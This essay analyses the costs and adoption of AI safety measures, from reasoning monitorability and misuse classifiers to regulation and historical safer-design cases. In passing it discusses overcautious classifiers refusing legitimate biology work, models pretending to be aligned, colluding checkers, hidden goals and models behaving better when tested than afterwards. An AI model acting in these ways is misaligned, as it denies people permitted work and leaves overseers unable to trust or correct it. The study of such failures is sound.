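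In the documentation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI described a commitment to keep its models' reasoning as easy to monitor as possible. That December, its researchers published a set of tests and reported that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power, which the researchers called a "monitorability tax". OpenAI's commitment is voluntary, and its competitors don't have to accept the extra computing.

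Leading models still wrote out their reasoning in late 2026, but the text was becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing down the steps (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither change required adopting latent reasoning. As models improve, they can do more within the calculation for a single token, so fewer problems require them to write out their steps. Developers can't prevent this by promising not to train the reasoning text directly.

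Researchers may be able to recover some of the missing reasoning from inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but hasn't written. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate a model's internal numerical values into sentences using two more copies of the model. One copy describes the values in words, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits something important should score badly.

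This training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Anthropic's researchers used other methods to check the translator's findings when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Scientist AI would not need translation because it would break its reasoning into explicit statements from the start.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a network's internal activity are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

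Lindsey gives both technical and urgent reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was working better than expected for such an incomplete method. The urgent reasons were that written reasoning was becoming less reliable as a safeguard and that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems. Investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted.

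Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which supports the technical explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed with progress towards full explanations, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a long list of possible concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. They had expected detectors built on these concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

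Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, simpler tools sometimes did just as well. When Anthropic wanted to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, the best method was to subtract a pattern of activity found by comparing a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues also saw no sign that readable networks would become efficient enough for the leading models.

Both teams work for competing companies, so their agreement doesn't rule out commercial pressure. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe, though Benton was not writing about the interpretability team. A company would be unlikely to give competition as a reason for changing a research programme.

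Still, commercial pressure alone explains the direction of the change poorly. OpenAI was under the same pressure in 2025 when it published its work on sparse networks, a long-term project with no obvious use in a product. The DeepMind researchers said they would want quick, measurable results even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because they had found it too easy to fool themselves without such results. Anthropic's team moved to other safety research, some of which makes the company's models safer to sell but also helps catch misconduct.

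Competition probably had more to do with the deadline. Companies are racing to release more capable models, which produce the incidents and the less readable reasoning that the team now has to deal with. A team that expected another 20 years of slow progress could have kept some people on the full explanation while others built monitors. The DeepMind researchers gave extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI was only two to five years away, in which case a project that needs ten years would be of little use.

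## The cost of AI safeguards and the rules that could require them

Most AI safeguards cost far less than weight-sparse networks, but they don't improve a model's answers, unlike written reasoning. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to get a costly safeguard adopted. Researchers can reduce its cost, or someone can get developers to accept the cost by persuading them one at a time or helping them act together.

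### Three kinds of alignment tax

Jan Leike, who helped develop RLHF and later led alignment research at OpenAI, divides the cost into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses. Leike measures it by the extra computing needed to win that ability back. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers for a tenth of its tasks and one for the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike put this at 40, overlooking that the model would have written one of the four answers anyway.)

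A development tax covers researchers, raters and computing. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT it was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. Most of this work takes about the same effort for a small model as for a large one, so the tax is a smaller share of the development cost for the most expensive models.

Finally, safeguards cause delay. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a product that followed instructions, though it could later do the same job in three.

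Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter limits than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people used the rivals. Leike points out that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is only suggestive. A monopolist would dislike the tax too, since customers pay less for a weaker model and nothing for one that hasn't been released.

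The tax matters less for work that a company doesn't sell. Suppose AI systems did the alignment research for a new model at 1 percent of the model's development cost. A tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to 11 percent, which a company could probably afford.

### Safeguards that pay for themselves

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay from AE Studio, argues that some techniques make a model both safer and more capable. Its main example is RLHF. It cites 2022 Anthropic research in which RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but larger ones more capable.

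A commenter objected that this uses the wrong comparison, because a company could also use RLHF to train its model to be as helpful as possible and never refuse anything. A model that refuses dangerous requests is less useful to some customers than that one, so its tax is still positive. The objection seems right about refusals, because although RLHF beat a raw language model, a company deciding how cautious to make its chatbot is choosing between two kinds of RLHF.

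Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could improve AI on average while the easiest powerful system to build remained dangerous. The essay replied that techniques which helped with both would still be worth finding, because companies would adopt them without being asked.

A costly safeguard might also be affordable if developers used it only for the few tasks where a mistake would be disastrous. If a very careful agent costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one but handles only one task in 1,000, total costs rise by about 10 percent. Companies similarly let only a few trusted employees make payments from their bank accounts.

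That 10 percent is still the figure Leike feared might be too high. The plan also depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance. A database migration at a bank is easy to label as critical, but an agent doing routine programming may find a password that gives it access to something much more important.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has used this kind of selective spending to make one safeguard, the misuse classifier, much cheaper. This is a smaller AI system that checks a chatbot's conversations for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. It protects the public from some of the chatbot's users. Claude generates the classifier's training examples from written rules about what is allowed, which permit a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas.

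According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. An improved version reduced the success rate of automated test attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) later said that these costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

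Their next version works in two stages:

1. A very cheap check, called a probe, looks for signs of harmful content in the internal values that Claude has already calculated while answering. The method came out of interpretability research.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a stronger system examines both the request and the answer and decides whether to block it.

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers the second, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needs about 1 percent more computing. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, compared with an earlier rate of 0.38 percent.

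Safeguards again became more burdensome for users when Anthropic released a more capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The company therefore blocked it from answering almost all biology questions at launch and had an older model, Opus 5, answer them instead. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted what Leike calls a performance tax.

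Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking became a running joke. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the older model by about 85 percent. Fable 5 still doesn't answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on it for research.

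Some customers seem to have reacted as Leike predicted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interventions. This is one person's account, and his business benefits when customers use several models. But Anthropic did respond to such complaints, and its September update, released with Fable 5.1, also cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60 percent for some users.

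Anthropic initially hid another of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted help with developing advanced language models, work that Anthropic's competitors do. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Customers can't take a safeguard's drawbacks into account if they don't know about them.

The computing figures also omit the work of making sure a classifier runs everywhere it should. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

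### Removing hazardous material from training data

A classifier works only while the company runs the model on its own servers. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier. Developers of these open-weight models can instead try to prevent the dangerous ability from forming.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Software first checked every document against a list of technical terms. About 92 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the more precise version of the filter, a small AI classifier processed the rest and selected which to remove. Running this classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

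The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but roughly as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted deliberate retraining on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers still recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

This is an unusually small burden for a safeguard, but the models were small and the team had not trained them to compete with commercial ones. The tests consisted mostly of questions with short answers, so they can't show whether filtering would make a large agent worse at days of laboratory planning, where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap more.

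In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a leading commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

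The cuts therefore removed about a tenth of the model's measured hacking ability, and the released model was still more than twice as good at hacking as the one it replaced. Much of that ability probably comes from programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. The filtering did little to hurt the model's competitiveness, but it also reduced the risk only modestly.

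### Do cheap safeguards fail together?

Developers usually combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. If they always fail in the same situations, the system still fails 10 percent of the time, as it would with one safeguard.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out which alignment techniques are likely to fail together. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. One condition is that developers won't pay for it. The other six are:

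- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
- AI systems that are supposed to check one another collude.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

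| Technique | How it works | Is cost a barrier? | How many of the six conditions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge the model's answers | No | 5 |
| AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI | An AI judges the answers using written principles | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
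| Representation engineering | Developers change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | No | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | Yes | 1 |
| Scientist AI | A predictor without goals of its own answers questions | Yes | None, but 2 are unclear |

A plausible cause of this pattern is that RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap because they all fit the usual way of building a language model, and so they share its weaknesses. Companies that choose safeguards by price could end up with several that fail in the same situations.

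Dung and Mai based their ratings almost entirely on judgement, reasoning from published research about each technique instead of running tests, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some of the ratings in their table are inconsistent with their text. For example, they rate deception and collusion as no threat to iterated amplification in the table, but write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. They also describe extreme ability as a danger for Scientist AI in the text, but mark it as unclear in the table.

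Representation engineering is a bigger problem for the claim that cheap techniques share their weaknesses. The paper rates it as affordable but finds that only two of the six conditions would defeat it. In the discussion, however, the paper describes its cost as moderate and separates it from the cheap techniques. If it were counted as cheap, three cheap techniques would fit the pattern and one would not.

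The expensive techniques may also look better than RLHF because nobody has built them at full scale, whereas researchers have had years to discover how RLHF goes wrong in products used by millions. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid Scientist AI because of its cost, and they suggest public funding. LawZero has since obtained such funding from Canada and Germany.

### What company researchers publish

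In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked for research that companies neglect. They took 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them by approach. They then considered whether each approach would help a company's reputation, reduce its regulatory burden or make its products more useful.

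They found few or no papers on building deliberately misaligned models to study, preventing harm when many AI systems interact, or designing systems to be safe from the start. They saw little reason for companies to take up this work and thought progress might depend on governments, charities and universities.

The prediction has only partly held up. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective so its researchers could practise finding it, and researchers at Google and Google DeepMind helped design CaMeL, whose security guarantee is built into the system. Both projects were closer to the companies' needs than the 2024 analysis suggested. Companies have to investigate misbehaving models, and they can't sell agents to banks if any email can take control of the agents. Counting papers also misses unpublished work and gives a short paper the same weight as a project that took a large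 team two years.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and make it harder for the company that paused to do useful safety research.

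The argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone bears the entire cost while the public remains exposed to its rivals' models. But a promise to pause constrains a company only if the company keeps it when doing so is expensive, and every leading developer could give the same excuse. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 cited the decision when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

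If competition deters developers from pausing, a law that binds all of them should help. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

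Unlicensed evaluators are a risk if companies can choose which ones to use, as software vendors did under the Common Criteria. The court test would be hard to meet for the dangers that most worry alignment researchers, because a deceptive model might show no clear sign of danger before it did harm. Still, unlike a voluntary promise, the bill would have applied to Anthropic's competitors as well.

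The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, shows how much developers will accept without a law. The signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Because a company could keep these promises at almost no cost, they are easy to sign but unlikely to change which safeguards it uses.

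### Europe waits for its standards

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it leaves many technical details to standards bodies. It requires AI-generated content to be marked, and it also requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" requires.

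In 2023, the European Commission asked for these standards by the spring of 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. The first major draft, on how companies should manage quality, went out for public comment that October. By then, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

They got most of what they wanted when an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. The amendment, in force since July 27, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had a legitimate complaint about the late standards, since they would have had to redesign products without knowing what would count as compliance. But companies also help write the standards,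 so letting the duties slip when the standards are late rewards delay.

These duties mostly concern how organisations use AI. They do not require developers of language models to choose a particular alignment technique. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties to test them and reduce risks, but can largely choose their own methods.

### Safety work as an argument against regulation

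Companies can use their safety research to argue that they need less supervision. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how this works with evaluations, the tests companies use to decide whether a model is dangerous. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety policies. When a government proposes binding rules, the companies describe the same tests as too immature to write into law. Money then goes into improving the tests, which makes the voluntary policies look more credible.

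In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in comments on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The year before, OpenAI had urged the US government to help improve evaluations. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing the software's importance to innovation, and the final law contains a partial exemption. The number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

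Yew and Judge's evidence shows how companies use safety techniques in arguments, but not why companies developed them. They also don't claim that the techniques don't work. The tests could really be immature, and companies could still be using that as an excuse to oppose binding rules. One way to tell a sincere objection from an excuse is to see whether a company names the evidence that would justify a binding rule and supports the rule once that evidence exists.

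Evidence also supports Amodei's warning about acting too early. A law requiring Anthropic's classifiers as they stood in February 2025 would have imposed nearly 24 percent extra computing, when a better design needed only about 1 percent a year later. A law requiring sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have committed companies to a method that often did no better than simpler ones. If one company held the patents on a required technique, its competitors would have to pay whatever it asked.

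Regulators can avoid much of this by setting a required result and letting companies choose the method, as the CPSC proposed to do for table saws. This is already practical for misuse classifiers. An independent laboratory could measure how many test attacks a system blocks and how many harmless requests it refuses, and a regulator could tighten the limits as the technology improved. Hidden goals are much harder to regulate this way because no test can yet establish that a model has none, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

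## What decided the cases

A government could have required the safer design in most of the nine cases, but companies and engineers usually made the decision. The table compares the conditions they faced. A case with both a win and a loss has a row for each. A design "helps its first adopter" if it protects that organisation or its users before anyone else adopts it.

| Safer design | Who bears the harm without it? | Who pays for it? | Can buyers see the difference? | Does it help its first adopter? | Who controls the default? | Does it threaten the chooser's revenue? | Could anyone require it? | Outcome |
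|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-sensing saws | Saw users | Buyers | Yes | Yes | Saw makers | Yes, through lost sales of cheap saws | The CPSC, which gave up | Lost, except at SawStop |
| Cookie block, 1997 | Web users | Advertising networks | Hardly | Yes | Netscape, Microsoft | Yes, through business customers | A government | Lost |
| Cookie block in Safari and Firefox | Web users | Publishers, advertisers | Hardly | Yes | Apple, Mozilla | Little | A government | Won |
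| Do Not Track | Web users | Advertising companies | No | No | Browser makers, websites | Yes, for websites | A government | Lost |
| Removing cookies from Chrome | Web users | Publishers, advertisers | Hardly | Yes | Google | Partly | A government, though the CMA could also delay it | Lost |
| SSH | Organisations with remote servers | The same organisations | Yes | Yes | Administrators | No | Employers | Won |
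| HTTPS | Website visitors | Websites | Yes, since Chrome's warnings | At first only shops and banks | Websites, later browser makers | No | Card companies, for shops | Won |
| DNSSEC | Website visitors | Domain owners, internet providers | No | Little | Domain owners, internet providers | No | Governments, for their own agencies | Mostly lost |
| BGPsec | Networks and their customers | Networks | No | Hardly | Network operators | No | Nobody worldwide | Lost |
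| RPKI | Networks and their customers | Networks | No | Yes | Network operators, registries | No | Nobody worldwide | Spreading |
| Encryption on WhatsApp | Users | WhatsApp | Partly | Yes | WhatsApp | No | A government | Won |
| Encryption on Instagram | Users | Meta | Hardly | Yes | Meta | Little, but it added legal risk | A government, but a court forbade it | Lost |
| Encrypted iCloud backups in Britain | Users | Apple | Partly | Yes | Apple | No | A government, but Britain's opposed it | Withdrawn for new users |
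| Rust in Android | Phone users | Google | No | Yes | Google | No | A government, but CISA only advised | Won for new code |
| RLHF | Chatbot users | Developers | They saw better answers | Yes | AI developers | No, it helped sales | A government | Won |
| Watermark on ChatGPT's text | Readers | OpenAI | No | Little | OpenAI | Yes | The EU, in part | Held back |
| Watermark on Gemini's text | Readers | Google | No | Little | Google | Little | The EU, in part | Released |
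| CaMeL | Agents' users | Developers, users | Hardly | Yes | Agent developers | Slightly | A government | Chrome borrowed parts |
| Scientist AI | Everyone | Donors and governments so far | Not yet | Unclear | AI developers | Yes, if it replaced agents | A government | Unfinished |
| Weight-sparse networks | Users, the public | Developers | No | Yes | AI developers | Yes, through much weaker models | A government | Lost |
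| Written reasoning | Users, the public | Customers | They saw better answers | Yes | AI developers | No, it helped sales | A government | Won, but getting less informative |

### Causes found in both wins and losses

Whether the harm fell on outsiders doesn't explain which safer designs won, although it is a standard explanation for too little spending on safety. Google paid for Rust even though phone owners would have suffered most of the attacks, and websites paid for HTTPS to protect their visitors. Most people buying saws passed up the brake, even though their own fingers were at risk.

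Whether buyers can see a design's safety benefit doesn't explain which designs won either. Android's programmers adopted Rust even though phone buyers can't tell which language they used. Other saw manufacturers left out SawStop's brake even though SawStop advertises it heavily. Customers did notice a difference from RLHF and written reasoning, but they saw better answers, not lower risk.

When one company controls the default, the outcome comes faster and affects more people, but the safer design may win or lose. Google kept third-party cookies in Chrome and used the same browser to push websites towards HTTPS. WhatsApp encrypted everyone's messages with an update, and Meta removed Instagram's option to encrypt messages just as easily.

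Governments' power to require a design explains little about the outcomes, because a government had that power in nearly every case and seldom used it. The clearest uses of state power went against the safer design: a New Mexico court kept encryption off Instagram, and a secret British order led Apple to withdraw its encryption option. The cases as a whole therefore offer little evidence about how well requiring the safer design would have worked.

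### Two conditions that fit most of the results

The safer design usually won if it helped its first adopter and did not threaten the revenue of whoever controlled the default. Nineteen of the 21 rows have a reasonably clear outcome (all but CaMeL and Scientist AI), and this rule fits 16 of them. One exception is Gemini's watermark, which Google released even though marking only one company's text does little good. The other two are encryption on Instagram and in British iCloud accounts, where legal pressure worked against the safer design.

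Comparing pairs of similar cases gives the best evidence. Netscape, Microsoft and Apple could all have blocked third-party cookies, but only Apple, which had little advertising income at stake, did. Safari was also new, so advertisers had less to lose from Apple's decision and may have put less pressure on the company.

BGPsec and RPKI both protect networks against false routes, and neither threatens operators' income. RPKI helps a network that adopts it alone, while BGPsec hardly helps until other networks adopt it too, though RPKI is probably also cheaper. OpenAI and Google both had a working watermark, but OpenAI depended much more on chatbot users who might leave.

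In several cases, more than one cause would have been enough to block the safer design, so removing one might have changed nothing. Price might have kept the brake off cheap saws even without SawStop's patents. Google's reasons for keeping the cookies may have included lost revenue, the CMA's conditions and the American court case over Chrome. DNSSEC faced a standoff between domain owners and internet providers, faulty network equipment, and competition from HTTPS certificates.

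### Losses with a technical cause

Most of the safer designs lost partly because of cost or poor performance. Weight-sparse networks needed so much extra computing that no company could have used them for a leading model. DNSSEC prevented some visitors from reaching websites, BGPsec needed nearly every network to take part, and text watermarks often failed on short or reworded passages.

Other designs worked but took away something people had good reason to want. Removing cookies cost publishers income, and encrypting Messenger hid child abuse from Meta.

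The loss of the 1997 cookie rule is the hardest to explain on technical grounds, because Netscape had already built the option. The saw brake also worked, but it was too expensive for the cheapest saws. Very few of the losing designs both worked well and cost little.

### A test case: contact tracing in 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Most of these apps used Bluetooth to exchange frequently changing codes with nearby phones. White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health?*, explain two ways to use the codes once someone reports an infection:

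- In a centralised app, a health authority's server creates the codes and keeps a permanent number for each user. The infected person's phone uploads the codes it has received from others. The server works out whose they are and alerts those people.
- In a decentralised app, each phone creates its own codes. The infected person's phone uploads the codes it has sent out, and every other phone checks whether it has stored any of them.

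The decentralised design protects people better from a government, or from someone who breaks into its server, because the server holds no record of who met whom. Singapore used a centralised app, and in June 2020 a minister said there was no intention of using it to catch rule-breakers. The following January, ministers admitted that the data had already served as evidence in a murder case, as CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* recounts.

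The decentralised design gives less protection against other users. Someone could record a neighbour's codes and later check whether they appear among infected people's codes. In a survey cited by White and van Basshuysen, people worried more about this kind of leak than about the risks of a central database.

Britain, France and Germany initially preferred the centralised design, partly because it would have given health officials more data. But Apple limited how apps could use Bluetooth while running in the background. On April 10, Apple and Google announced an interface that would let official apps avoid this limit if they were decentralised and did not collect location data. The interface drew on a design that European academics had published as *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020).

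Britain built an app of each kind and compared them. In *NHS COVID 19 App*, a memo to the health secretary, Gould and Bailie (2020) reported that the centralised app detected 69 percent of contacts on Android phones but only 4 percent on iPhones. The app using Apple and Google's interface detected 99 percent on both but was worse at judging distance. According to the BBC's *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model*, it sometimes could not tell a phone in a pocket one metre away from a phone in a hand three metres away. Gould and Bailie concluded that neither app was ready and recommended dropping the centralised one.

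Germany had already switched in April. *Governing digital crisis responses* (Buesching, Steininger and Veit, 2022) quotes a German health ministry source who thought pressuring Apple was pointless because it was clear that "Apple would not budge". France publicly asked Apple to change its policy, and when Apple refused, France released a centralised app anyway. People downloaded it 1.9 million times in the first three weeks, but it sent only 13 warnings. The iPhone problem can't be the only reason for so few warnings, because few people were using the app.

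The two-condition rule predicts this result if Apple and Google count as the choosers. The decentralised design was useful to the first country that adopted it, and it didn't threaten either company's revenue. But in March 2020 an observer would probably have named governments as the choosers, since they were commissioning the apps. Governments had no revenue at stake, but they wanted the data, so a centralised app would have seemed more likely to win. The table is useful only to someone who already knows who has the power to decide. In this case, that power came from a restriction Apple had introduced before the pandemic to protect privacy and save battery.

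The case also complicates the explanation for Instagram and iCloud, because three large European governments wanted the less private design and two of them gave way. But France had only made a request, while Britain's later demand for iCloud data was a legal order.

Apple feared that other governments would turn a centralised interface into a surveillance tool, according to Buesching and colleagues' ministry source. Sharon (2020) warned in *Blind-sided by privacy?* that the focus on privacy obscured the danger of unelected companies shaping public health policy. In 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the English app that would have let users upload a history of places they had visited.

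The private design worked. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimate that in its first year the app prevented about a million infections and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000, depending on how people responded to its warnings). White and van Basshuysen think a centralised app might have done better, because it could have let people report symptoms before getting a test, then used later reports from their contacts to identify false alarms. Britain could not find out, because its centralised app could not get proper access to iPhones.

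### Why the comparison may mislead

Studying only losing designs would have been worse. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) describes scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, and concluded that tight government control over workers' organisations helped growth, because all of those governments had it. When Geddes added slower-growing countries, the pattern disappeared, because their governments controlled workers' organisations just as often. Someone who studied only losing designs might similarly blame hidden quality for the losses and miss that Rust won despite it.

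But even with wins included, the sample is biased. People tend to remember a losing design if an inventor, a campaign group or a lawsuit keeps drawing attention to it. The public learned about OpenAI's watermark from a newspaper report, and companies have probably dropped other safeguards without anyone outside finding out. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that abandoned technologies tend to fall into obscurity, and that people often wrongly assume they were never viable. Successful safer designs are also easy to overlook, since few people now think of SSH as something anyone had to choose.

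Geddes adds that choosing cases by region can be as misleading as choosing them by outcome, because growth in East Asia was unusually high. Nearly all the cases in the table come from computing, where companies seldom pay for the harm their products cause and can change a product with an update. So the rule might not hold for medicines, which regulators must approve before anyone can sell them.

Anyone filling in the table already knows who won, which can influence the choice between "little" and "yes". The rule could also fit by luck. Reducing each of the seven columns about causes to yes or no would allow 84 rules that combine two conditions. A rule no better than a coin toss would get at least 16 of 19 rows right about once in 450 tries, but the chance that at least one of the 84 would do so could be as high as 19 percent. The rows also aren't fully independent, since Google made the decision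 in several of them.

Most losing designs were never fully deployed, so some look better than they were and others look worse. Researchers found the leaks in the Privacy Sandbox only because they had detailed designs and working tools to examine, and similar faults can go unnoticed in a vaguer proposal. Anthropic made its misuse classifiers much cheaper within a year because it kept working on them, whereas an abandoned design gets no such improvements.

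### How alignment resembles the earlier cases

Customers can't see how a company trained its model, and they have no good way to test it for hidden goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a group of experts from many countries, finds that developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards. It also notes that current methods of verifying a model's safety are rarely competitive in practice. A few companies set the default for most users, as they do with browsers.

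The company that pays for safety often keeps only part of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. The developer decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a price for access and can add its own safety training.

The developer may invest too little in safety because the firms keep some of the gain. Suppose $1 million of training would save the firms $1.5 million. If the developer can recover only half of those savings through higher prices, it loses $250,000. But the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would increase safety, but a strict one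 could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures, such as bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes.

### How alignment differs

A misaligned model can harm the company that built it, whereas third-party cookies mostly harmed other people. AI companies use their own models to write code and do research, so they would be among the first to suffer from a model that sabotaged that work. They have a selfish reason to pay for safety, as Google did with Rust.

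That reason is weaker than it looks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, much as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt nuclear power, but that its competitors would bear most of the cost. Suppose an accident would cost five companies $20 billion each, not counting harm to the public, and one of them could reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point by buying a $500 million safeguard. On average, the safeguard would save the industry $1 billion but save that company only $200 million, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

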